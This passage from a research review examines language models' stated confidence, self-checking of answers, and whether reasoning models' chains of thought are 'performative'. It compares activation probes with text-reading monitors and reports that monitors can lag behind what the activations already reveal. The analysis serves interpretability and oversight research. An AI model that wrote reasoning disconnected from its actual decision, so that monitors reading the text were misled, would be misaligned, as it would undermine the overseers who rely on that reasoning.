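The ablation experiment replaced the newline's activations with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25, so the model relies on the newline to some extent.

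These results could also occur if the newline only records what the answer was. To test this, the researchers copied the newline's activations from one question into another, matching the pairs for length. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than the disruption from swaps between answers with similar ratings. The newline must therefore carry information that affects ratings in the same way across unrelated questions. That information could be confidence or general familiarity with the names in a question.

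Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions kept activations within the natural range, but at the newline their figures support this only for the weaker steering vectors. With the stronger vectors, the activations' similarity to the originals was 0.992 to 0.994, below the natural range of 0.998 to 1. General disruption is still unlikely to explain the effect on ratings, because equally large changes at the next token had no effect.

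### From the answer to the rating

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The researchers blocked it between chosen tokens to test which routes the rating depends on. When they blocked attention from the final colon to the question and the answer, the first token of the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than when they blocked a control route. The rating therefore doesn't depend on information moving directly from the question and answer to the colon.

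Kumaran and colleagues' claim that this rules out just-in-time computation holds only for computation at the colon. More than a hundred instruction tokens lie between the newline and the colon, and each can attend to the answer. The model could begin computing its confidence at those tokens, after the request, and pass the result to the colon. Blocking the colon from attending to the newline had no effect in this prompt, so the information can travel through intermediate tokens.

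The researchers also blocked attention from all later tokens at once:

| Blocked source of information | Ratings whose first token changed |
|---|---|
| The newline | 20% |
| The last answer token | 50% |
| The last answer token, except that the newline can still read it | 20% |
| The whole answer | 70% |
| The whole answer, except that the newline can still read it | 40% |

When only the newline could attend to the last answer token, 80% of ratings still began with the same token, so the newline can carry much of the information used for the rating. But 80% also stayed the same when no later token could attend to the newline, so other routes can largely replace it. When only the newline could attend to any part of the answer, 40% of ratings changed, which suggests that later tokens normally take some information directly from the answer.

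A shorter prompt, which asked for a digit from 0 to 9, made the direct route easier to detect. Blocking the colon from attending to the newline now changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The order of these layers is consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. The experiments are good evidence that Gemma uses stored information when it rates an answer, but not that this is the main route in every prompt or that the stored information is already a rating.

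### What token probabilities leave out

The researchers then tested whether the newline merely stores the token probabilities used to select the answer, as it would under a first-order account. They summarised the log-probabilities of each answer in six ways, including the average, the lowest value and the value for the first token. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the newline explained another 38%.

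Kumaran and colleagues also steered, patched and ablated the activations at the last token before the answer, which produce the logits for the answer's first token. These interventions had no effect on stated confidence. The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a separate and richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

Log-probabilities may be too weak a baseline to support that conclusion. They depend on the wording as well as the answer, so they can be low even when the model gives one answer a high probability overall. A rating based on the total probability of all the answer's wordings would still be first-order, even though it would differ from the log-probabilities. Grouping sampled answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, would give a fairer comparison.

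The "richer" evaluation behind stated confidence was also no better overall at identifying correct answers. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability.

Kumaran's follow-up study, which found that stated confidence predicts abstention better than correctness, offers another interpretation. He trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later keep its answer (AUROC about 0.94) much better than whether the answer was correct (about 0.66). Log-probabilities and stated confidence together predicted correctness about as well as the probes did. The additional information in the activations therefore seems to concern what the model will do with its answer more than how good the answer is. Gemma 3 27B showed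 the same pattern.

### Other models and the reporting token

Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results to Gemma, though steering had weaker effects. In both models, the effects at the newline came at earlier layers than those at the final colon. The newline also mattered when Gemma answered mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions.

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping the newline's activations changed its ratings, but ablating them did not. Probes could recover its stated confidence from many tokens in the reasoning, most accurately from the last one. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that ablation had no effect because the model can use the confidence signal at these other tokens when the newline's is missing. If so, Magistral doesn't need the signal at the newline to produce a rating.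 The model rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so there was little variation to study.

Processing at the reporting token may change the rating. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured how far the logits for high ratings exceeded those for low ones. They then looked for the components responsible for this gap, using cases where the model was confidently wrong and became less confident when they replaced its answer with the correct one.

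In both models, a small set of components in the middle and late layers raised confidence at the last token of the prompt. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Steering ten of the components reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. These results suggest that a stated rating can combine a stored signal with a general tendency to report high confidence. The lower ECE does not show that the models became better at recognising their mistakes, because lowering every rating can improve the calibration of an overconfident model.

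### Checking an answer and trying again

If the signal at the newline is an assessment of the answer, it should also help a model catch its mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma 3 27B answered each question and rated its confidence. A new prompt then included its answer and asked whether it was correct. The model replied "Y" or "N" and gave a second answer. It received no outside feedback, and it always wrote its most probable token, so no correction could come from random sampling.

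Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers measured how well its verdicts separated the two groups with d′, a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so a share of 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. Gemma's d′ was 1.67, so it could detect some errors despite its strong tendency to say yes.

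Gemma rejected 540 of its wrong answers and changed 528 of them. It also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just accepted. Altogether it changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the replacements were correct. Rejecting an answer made Gemma much more likely to change it, but hardly affected the chance that the new answer was right.

Stated confidence predicted the model's verdicts on its wrong answers better than log-probabilities did. It separated the answers the model accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.481 for log-probabilities, which is about the same as guessing. The model gave both the confidence rating and the verdict after it had a complete answer to process, so the result shows that these two later judgments agree with each other more than either agrees with the original token probabilities.

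The model was worse at catching its own mistakes than at catching other wrong answers. In a separate test on 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a model's own answers may be harder for it to judge because they lie close to the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects. They also found that models of every size could judge answers from smaller models more easily.

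### Predicting verdicts and corrections

The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations at the newline after the answer, before the request to check it. They compared the probes with a combination of behavioural signals, such as log-probabilities, stated confidence and the strength of the model's yes-or-no verdict. The signals in the combination varied with the outcome being predicted. These were the AUROCs:

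| Outcome | Answers included | Behavioural signals | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepts its answer | All 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The model accepts its answer | 1,764 wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| The model changes its answer | 1,764 wrong answers | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| The second answer is correct | 1,764 wrong answers | 0.724 | 0.751 |
| The second answer is correct | 856 wrong answers that it changed | 0.475 | 0.614 |

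The two scores for a correct second answer differ because the first includes answers that the model did not change. An unchanged wrong answer stays wrong, so a probe can reach a fairly high score just by predicting whether the model will change its answer. Including only changed answers removes this shortcut, and the score falls to 0.614.

The behavioural score for accepting an answer falls from 0.908 to 0.715 for a similar reason. The 0.908 score is based partly on whether the answer was correct, which doesn't help predict acceptance when every answer is wrong.

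Some of the paper's AUROCs vary even when the target and the answers seem to be the same. On wrong answers, the appendix gives 0.703 for stated confidence and 0.530 for log-probabilities, instead of 0.737 and 0.481, and a plot gives 0.892 for the newline probe instead of 0.958. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which may come from fitting the predictors in different ways or on different sets of answers. In every version, the newline probe does best and log-probabilities are close to chance.

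The probe's score of 0.958 among wrong answers shows that the activations contain the verdict the model is about to give. Across all the questions, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the probe's high scores as evidence that the model has more information about its accuracy than it reports, but the 0.958 score can't measure information about accuracy because all the answers in that group are wrong.

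Predicting whether a correction will succeed is the better evidence that the model has unreported knowledge, because it requires predicting whether the second answer will be true. The effect was small in Gemma on TriviaQA and somewhat larger in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe scored 0.679 on changed answers and behavioural signals scored 0.575.

The probe scored 0.862 when Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That task has only three possible answers, so ruling one out leaves two. A probe trained to predict successful corrections on one task performed close to chance on the other, so the results do not point to a general signal that an error is fixable.

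Scores were also high, from 0.813 to 0.859, when Gemma replaced GPT-4o's wrong answers. Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly, and 83% to 89% of its replacements were right. In this test, predicting a successful correction is close to predicting whether the model knows the answer, which is easier than predicting whether it can fix its own mistake.

### Two copies of the signal

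The researchers also tested whether the signal at the newline affects the verdict. They hid the answer by averaging its tokens, as in the earlier study, which lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 in a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring the newline's original activations at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring two of the tokens after the newline had no effect, even though probes could also predict the verdict from them.

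Ablating the newline alone had almost no effect on error detection. Ablating the last token of the answer severely disrupted error detection at early and middle layers, but the model recovered by layer 30. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 when the researchers ablated the last answer token and 0.31 when they ablated both tokens. The two tokens therefore seem to carry overlapping information, and the newline matters most when the last answer token is ablated. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

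Together, the experiments support the third claim about confidence signals, that changing the signal changes the decision. They do not show that the model normally depends on the newline to catch its errors. The last answer token matters more in ordinary runs, but it also represents the answer, so ablating it removes both the answer and any assessment of it.

### Does this show second-order confidence?

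Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models have a second-order confidence system, meaning that they evaluate an answer partly separately from choosing it, so the evaluation can conflict with the choice. They rely on Fleming and Daw's argument that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors.

This argument works for a choice between two options but not for an open question. Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.3 and seven other answers 0.1 each. The best answer is still probably wrong. A first-order system that reported the 0.3 would reject the answer without a second evaluation.

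Log-probabilities don't predict which wrong answers the model rejects. This is stronger evidence for a separate evaluation, but it depends on how well log-probabilities measure the model's preference for an answer. The researchers sampled each question 20 times and counted how often the samples matched the correct answer. For a wrong answer, a more useful first-order measure would be how often the samples matched the model's own answer. If that share predicted whether the model rejected its answer, the case for a separate evaluation would be much weaker.

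Two studies also report that related signals have almost perpendicular directions in a model's activations. In Gemma, the direction that predicts the verdict and the one that predicts how reliably the model can answer the question had a cosine similarity of 0.007, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a similarity below 0.04 between the directions for stated confidence and accuracy in the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence and 55% in accuracy.

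Low similarity between probes is weak evidence that two signals are independent. Gemma's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, and the similarity between two random directions in that space typically has a magnitude of about 0.01. Kumaran and colleagues report that their verdict probes for trivia questions and sentence pairs had a similarity of only 0.13, yet the probe trained on sentence pairs predicted the verdicts on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.934.

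Convincing evidence against a first-order account would not establish a second-order one, because Fleming and Daw showed that their postdecisional model, in which evidence keeps accumulating after the choice, can also detect errors. In their comparison, only the second-order model predicts that the act of choosing an answer changes confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found something similar in language models, which gave the same answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own. A second-order rater that considers itself reliable should do this, but so would a model with a simple bias towards its own replies. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A useful test would be to vary how reliable the model has been on a type of question and see whether the increase in confidence varies with it.

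### A separate evaluator or a second reading?

In Fleming and Daw's theory, second-order confidence doesn't require a dedicated part for judging answers. The confidence variable can come from the same neural activity at a later time or from a noisy readout of it. A language model could therefore produce second-order confidence by rereading its answer, even if it uses the same parameters and knowledge as before.

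Kumaran and colleagues compare answering to recall and checking to recognition. Someone may be unable to recall the capital of Australia but recognise Canberra when they see it. Similarly, a model may fail to retrieve a fact when given only the question, but retrieve it when also given a proposed answer. Checking can then provide new information without a separate store of knowledge, because the model applies what it has learned to more text.

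The experiments fit this account well. The model checked its answers in a new prompt, without access to the activations that had produced them. It could also judge answers it had not written. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers predicted its verdicts about GPT-4o's clearly wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84. Much of what looks like self-evaluation may therefore be a general ability to judge whether an answer fits a question.

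If a model has no special insight into its own answers, another model with similar knowledge should judge them about as well. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged both sets better than Llama did. Qwen's greater knowledge probably explains the difference, since it also scored higher on the underlying test (83.5% against 78.3%).

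When Xiao and colleagues showed the models only the questions, Llama and Qwen predicted which ones Llama would get right about equally well (77.6% and 78.2% accuracy). Neither model had a noticeable advantage in predicting its own performance. However, these tests measured how well models predict correctness, so they do not show whether an outside model could predict Gemma's verdicts as well as a probe of Gemma's own activations can.

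Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that a model may still have some private information about what it knows. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would answer correctly, using either the model's own activations or another model's activations on the question alone. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe of one model could predict the other's results without any information specific to the other model.

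Ashuach and colleagues found that, on questions only one of two models answered correctly, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The factual advantage grew in later layers, which is consistent with each model retrieving the particular facts it has learned. This private information was available before the model wrote an answer, so it does not require a separate evaluator either.

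## Reading a reasoning model's answer before it finishes reasoning

Ashuach and colleagues could partly predict whether a model would be right before it wrote anything. Reasoning models raise a related problem, because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. If such a model's answer is already fixed after a few sentences, the model cannot have used the rest of the text to reach it. Researchers use "commitment" to mean the point after which further reasoning no longer changes the answer. (Kumaran used the word to mean a model's readiness to stand by an answer it has given.) Commitment is hard to observe, because an answer can be predictable long before it is fixed.

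### Three ways to read unfinished reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mainly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers cut each chain of thought off at many points. They used three methods to predict, from the part before the cut, which letter the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct.

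Forced answering makes the model answer before it finishes reasoning. The researchers add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, then convert the logits for A, B, C and D into probabilities. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses a similar method and credits the idea to a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues.

A monitor is a second language model that reads only the text. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it to name the answer the reasoning seemed to be leading to, rather than solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear direction.

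An attention probe reads the model's activations. An ordinary linear probe looks at one token, whereas an attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far and classifies that average. In its simplest form, with hₜ for the activations at token t:

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

score of answer k = wₖ · Σₜ aₜ hₜ

The attention probe learns a vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a vector wₖ for each answer. Suppose the model recalls a decisive fact at token 40 and then discusses the other options for 200 tokens. The attention probe can put most of its weight on token 40, but a linear probe at token 240 can use only the information still present in that token's activations.

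Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU responses, the best attention probe predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time. The best linear probe, which reads a single token, did so 31.9% of the time, and guessing gives about 28%. An answer may therefore be readable from the activations as a whole even when a single-token probe doesn't find one.

An attention probe might also compute the answer instead of reading one the model already has. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. This control is weak because a probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions whether or not probes can compute answers. A better test is whether the probe predicts the model's answer when that answer is wrong.

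### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probes and forced answering predicted R1's final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU reasoning "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were working out the answer when its activations already indicate one with high confidence.

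To quantify this, they divided each chain of thought into twenty equal parts, compared how fast each method's accuracy was rising in each part, and averaged the differences:

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
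| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe's accuracy stays at 0.9 while the monitor's climbs steadily from 0.4 to 0.9, the measure is 0.5. If both climb steadily by 0.5, it is zero, even if the probe is always 0.3 ahead. R1's 0.012 on hard questions therefore means that the probe and monitor improved together, but the text may still have revealed less than the activations did. The contrast between the two tests was much weaker in GPT-OSS.

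Part of the gap comes from the methods. The researchers instructed the monitor to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which delays its predictions. They also trained the probes only on MMLU, so the probes might be less accurate on GPQA-Diamond responses. But forced answering needs no training and shows the same contrast, so poor transfer cannot fully explain the gap.

On an easy question, the model's first impression will usually match its final answer, so any method that detects the first impression will score well, whether or not the model has committed to that answer. In one MMLU example, R1 was asked what a Python command prints. As it went through the options, the probe's confidence in B rose to 90%, but the answer was not yet fixed. At step 38 the model turned to how Python 3 differs from Python 2, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

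In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast by training a small network to predict a model's final answer from its activations at one token. They studied Qwen3-32B and a Qwen 2.5 7B model that they trained on the test tasks. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The network's accuracy stayed around 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%, although the whole sequence was in the prompt from the start. On easier tasks, early activations held what the researchers describe as a coarse gist of the answer.

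### Larger models and early stopping

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Averaged over all positions, the best probe predicted the final answer 55.4% of the time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for R1. In the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose mostly in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between probe and monitor in the first half was also narrower in the small models, so their text lagged less behind their activations. A likely reason for these differences is that larger models can recall more answers without working them out.

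However, the models differ in more than size. The smaller ones started out as Qwen 2.5 models rather than as versions of R1. The probes for the 14-billion-parameter model also failed at most layers, possibly because their training was unstable.

If a probe can read the answer early, a developer can stop the model and use the probe's prediction. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The figures differ in the detailed results for R1, where stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

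These savings are useful in practice but are weaker evidence that the model has already committed to its answer. Suppose stopping early makes three right answers wrong and three wrong answers right in every hundred answers. Accuracy stays the same, even though the skipped reasoning would have changed six answers.

### What "wait" indicates

Reasoning models often write phrases like "wait" or "let me reconsider". If these were only a habit of style, they should be just as common when the model's internal prediction never changes as when it does. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark corrections of earlier steps, sudden realisations, and reconsiderations as turning points. They then picked out the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout.

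The steadily confident responses contained 0.020 turning points per step, and the others contained 0.045. In GPT-OSS the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Comparing whole responses therefore links turning points to shifts in the model's internal prediction. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts goes too far, since steadily confident responses still had about half as many per step as the others. Question difficulty alone could also produce the pattern, if hard questions lead to both more hedging and less stable predictions.

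Evidence is inconsistent on whether turning points within a response, such as reconsiderations, coincide with changes in the model's internal prediction. The researchers looked for jumps of 20% in the top answer's probability between one step and the next, and checked whether turning points fell within ten steps of them. In R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, some results suggested that turning points came before the jump. Changing the window or the size of jump changed the results substantially. The internal prediction is more likely to have changed in a response with many "waits", but an individual "wait" does not reliably show where it changed.

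### The sentence where the answer appears

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tried to find the sentence at which a model settles on an answer. They forced gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence i with the largest increase in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i.

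The size of the largest increase in confidence is better evidence that models settle abruptly than the existence of a boundary, which the definition guarantees whenever a chain of thought raises confidence. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The models often kept hedging and rechecking after the boundary, with little effect on the forced answer.

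Scalena and colleagues conclude that the timing depends more on the model family than on difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues stress difficulty. The choice of questions may explain some of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues left out every problem the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found their clearest effect.

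They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics and forced a new answer. The model kept its original answer in 61% of cases when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. The two conditions are not quite comparable, because the model still had the intact early reasoning when the later numbers were wrong, but had no other reasoning to use when the early numbers were wrong. The later text still affected some answers, since 28% changed when half of its numbers were altered.

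Forcing a model to answer early reveals only what it would answer if it had to stop, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge. *Drop the Act* (2026) separates the question of when an answer becomes available from whether the written steps caused the model's internal computation. For example, an answer could be available at sentence 10 because sentences 1 to 9 produced it.

### Reading the next word instead of the answer

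A chain of thought that compares several options has to name them. Just before a name appears, the activations must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe for the final answer could succeed by detecting the option the model is about to mention. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a mathematics problem in which a lens reading of the answer rose only as the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", not during the step that contained the real inference.

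Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave models synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and asked them to write out their reasoning. In each response, they found the first mention of a wrong candidate that came before any mention of the right one, and recorded the activations at the token just before that mention. They trained two probes of the same design on these activations, one to predict the candidate the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer. They used only responses that ended with the correct answer, so the two targets always differed.

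The chance levels differ slightly too. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer succeeds one time in K, but the next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that merely learned to avoid the right one would succeed one time in K − 1. The researchers subtracted these baselines and called the difference the emission gap:

gap = (accuracy on next mention − average of 1/(K − 1)) − (accuracy on final answer − average of 1/K)

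In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next mention 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, and the final answer 22.1% of the time, against a baseline of 18.6%. After subtracting the baselines, the gap between the two accuracies was about 70 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy was 86.7% for the next mention and 24.0% for the final answer, and the gap was 57.5 points. A probe for the final answer reached 85.7% in Qwen3.5-4B one token before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but sixteen tokens earlier it was at chance.

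The probe could barely read the final answer from the activations just before the model wrote the next word. This result is more informative than the probe's success in finding the next word, which is expected at that point. To check that the probe could have found the final answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised accuracy to 31.7%, so the probe would have detected a real signal of that kind and size. It could still miss a real signal that takes another form.

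The researchers also replaced the activations before one mention of a candidate with those from before a mention of a different candidate. The model named the substituted candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. This is weak evidence, because the test was exploratory and a separate steering experiment failed its own checks, but it fits the idea that what a model is about to write can differ from what it will conclude.

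The objection is limited because the puzzles take several steps to solve, and the model may not have worked out the right answer when it first names a wrong candidate. The result shows what a probe can detect just before the model mentions a candidate, but not that this explains the early readings on MMLU.

### A counterexample and a failed comparison

Han and colleagues also ran their test on MMLU, using Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, and got the opposite result. They looked at every position where the model referred to an option other than its final answer within the next 64 tokens. At layer 22, over 467 questions, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, and the next-mention probe beat its own baseline by 23.0. At layer 31 the figures were 57.6 and 17.3.

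The sizes are not directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing. But other checks suggest that the final-answer reading is not just a by-product of the text. The probe beat its baseline by 40.2 points even before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. The probe was therefore reading the model's answer rather than solving the question, which the random-label control in *Reasoning Theater* could not establish.

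The two experiments differed in model, task, type of probe and choice of positions, so something among these reverses the order. Han and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by testing two models on both tasks under the MMLU procedure:

| Model | Synthetic puzzles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No valid result: only 2 of 12 next-mention probes improved on their training data | Final answer easier to read (exploratory) |
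| Qwen3-8B | No valid result: one next-mention probe at each layer got worse during training | Final answer easier to read |

The comparison failed because the next-mention probes for the puzzles did not train reliably. The researchers rightly do not treat this as evidence that the information was missing. For Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the final-answer probe had a 35.6-point advantage at layer 19, but the researchers consider this result exploratory because they changed the rules for it after a training check failed.

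Even so, the results for Qwen3.5-4B favoured the next mention in the original puzzle experiment and the final answer on MMLU, so a difference between models probably does not explain the whole reversal. It is still unclear whether the task, the probe or the positions explain it. For now, the objection is a reason to run the two-target test wherever someone reports an early answer, and the counterexample shows that an early answer can pass it.

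### Answers that settle late

Two other studies found that decisions became stable or readable only near the end of the reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on four-digit and six-digit addition at three stages of its later training. Each version continued from partial reasoning that it or another version had written, and Dalton forced an answer at each natural break. Dalton counted a model as committed from the first break after which every forced answer was correct.

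Halfway through the reasoning, 0% to 18.8% of cases met this standard, depending on which version wrote the reasoning and which continued it. At 80% of the way through, the range was still only 0% to 44.4%. Many of the models could answer correctly from the prompt alone, but gave wrong answers after the first few steps and correct ones again near the end. Dalton suggests that stopping a calculation partway can lead a model to report an intermediate result. If so, forced answering can miss an answer the model could otherwise have given.

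His definition is much stricter than that of Scalena and colleagues, because one later wrong answer cancels an earlier run of right ones. It also requires the answer to be correct, so a model that settles on a wrong sum never counts as committed.

Dalton contrasts this late commitment with information that probes could read earlier, but that information was about carries rather than the answer itself. At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted whether a column received a carry with about 71% to 74% accuracy, against a baseline of 57.3%. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, they were barely better than the baseline. Probes for the digits of the result did no better than always guessing the most common digit. The study therefore shows that some information needed to compute the answer can be readable long before the answer is stable. This is a weaker contrast than if the answer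 itself had been readable early.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation, reason about it, and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict the decision at four points in the reasoning. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, the probes' AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the 0.631 that a simple classifier achieved using only the words of the conversation. At the end of the reasoning, it jumped to 0.976.

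Part of that jump may come from the text. Mendi and Bent warn that by then the model may have just written that it should stay silent, which a probe could detect. The flat stretch before the jump is also uncertain, because their probes looked at single tokens, the kind of reading that failed in R1. It is more credible given that, when they fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, a linear probe predicted the decision from the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. Such probes can therefore find this kind of decision early when it is there, at least in the fine-tuned model. The study's 196 examples and four positions are too few to show exactly when in the last quarter the decision became readable.

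Mendi and Bent also showed that interrupting a model's reasoning can give misleading results. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Without usable reasoning, Qwen3-8B tends to speak almost every time, so some of the change came from disrupting the format rather than from losing the content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with the full text, which suggests that the content had a modest effect of its own.

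### Testing for commitment

Being able to read the answer early shows that the activations already contain enough information to predict the model's final answer. This establishes the second of the four claims about confidence signals, that the signal can be decoded before the decision. The early answer could already be fixed, or it could be a first guess that later reasoning usually confirms.

Good calibration doesn't show whether a model has already committed to an answer or could still change it. Suppose a probe predicts the model's final answer with 90% confidence on each of 100 questions, and 90 of the predictions match. The model might have been committed on all 100 questions, with the probe wrong about ten of them. The same result could occur if the model was undecided on every question, with a 10% chance each time that further reasoning would lead to a different answer.

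Researchers could separate the two cases by restarting the reasoning many times from the same point and randomly sampling the continuations. Whatever the probe showed, the model was committed in practice if all the continuations end in the same answer, but not if one in ten ends differently. Boppana and colleagues note that this kind of resampling can take too much compute for very large models or very long chains of thought, but a sample of questions would be enough to check what a given probe reading means. Unlike forced answering, resampling lets the model finish its reasoning normally. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that on forecasting questions, answers forced before any reasoning matched the usual ones 67% of the time. That figure does not show how many of the matching answers were already certain.

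Resampling measures whether the answer would change in ordinary use. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes this from whether contrary reasoning could still overturn the answer. Neither resampling nor testing with contrary reasoning shows that the signal a probe reads determines the answer. To test this, researchers would have to change the signal partway through the reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether the final answer changes more than it does after equally large edits elsewhere. They would also need to record the next mention, in case the edit changes only what the model is about to write. Han and colleagues list such an experiment as one they have not yet run, and say it should include a control intervention already known to work and a minimum effect size chosen in advance.

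## Changing a decision before the reasoning begins

Two studies come close to that experiment. In each, researchers found a direction in a model's activations that predicts its decision before the model has written any reasoning. They then steered the model along that direction and checked whether the decision changed. The decision was whether to call a tool in one study and how to answer a yes-or-no question in the other.

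### Deciding whether to call a tool

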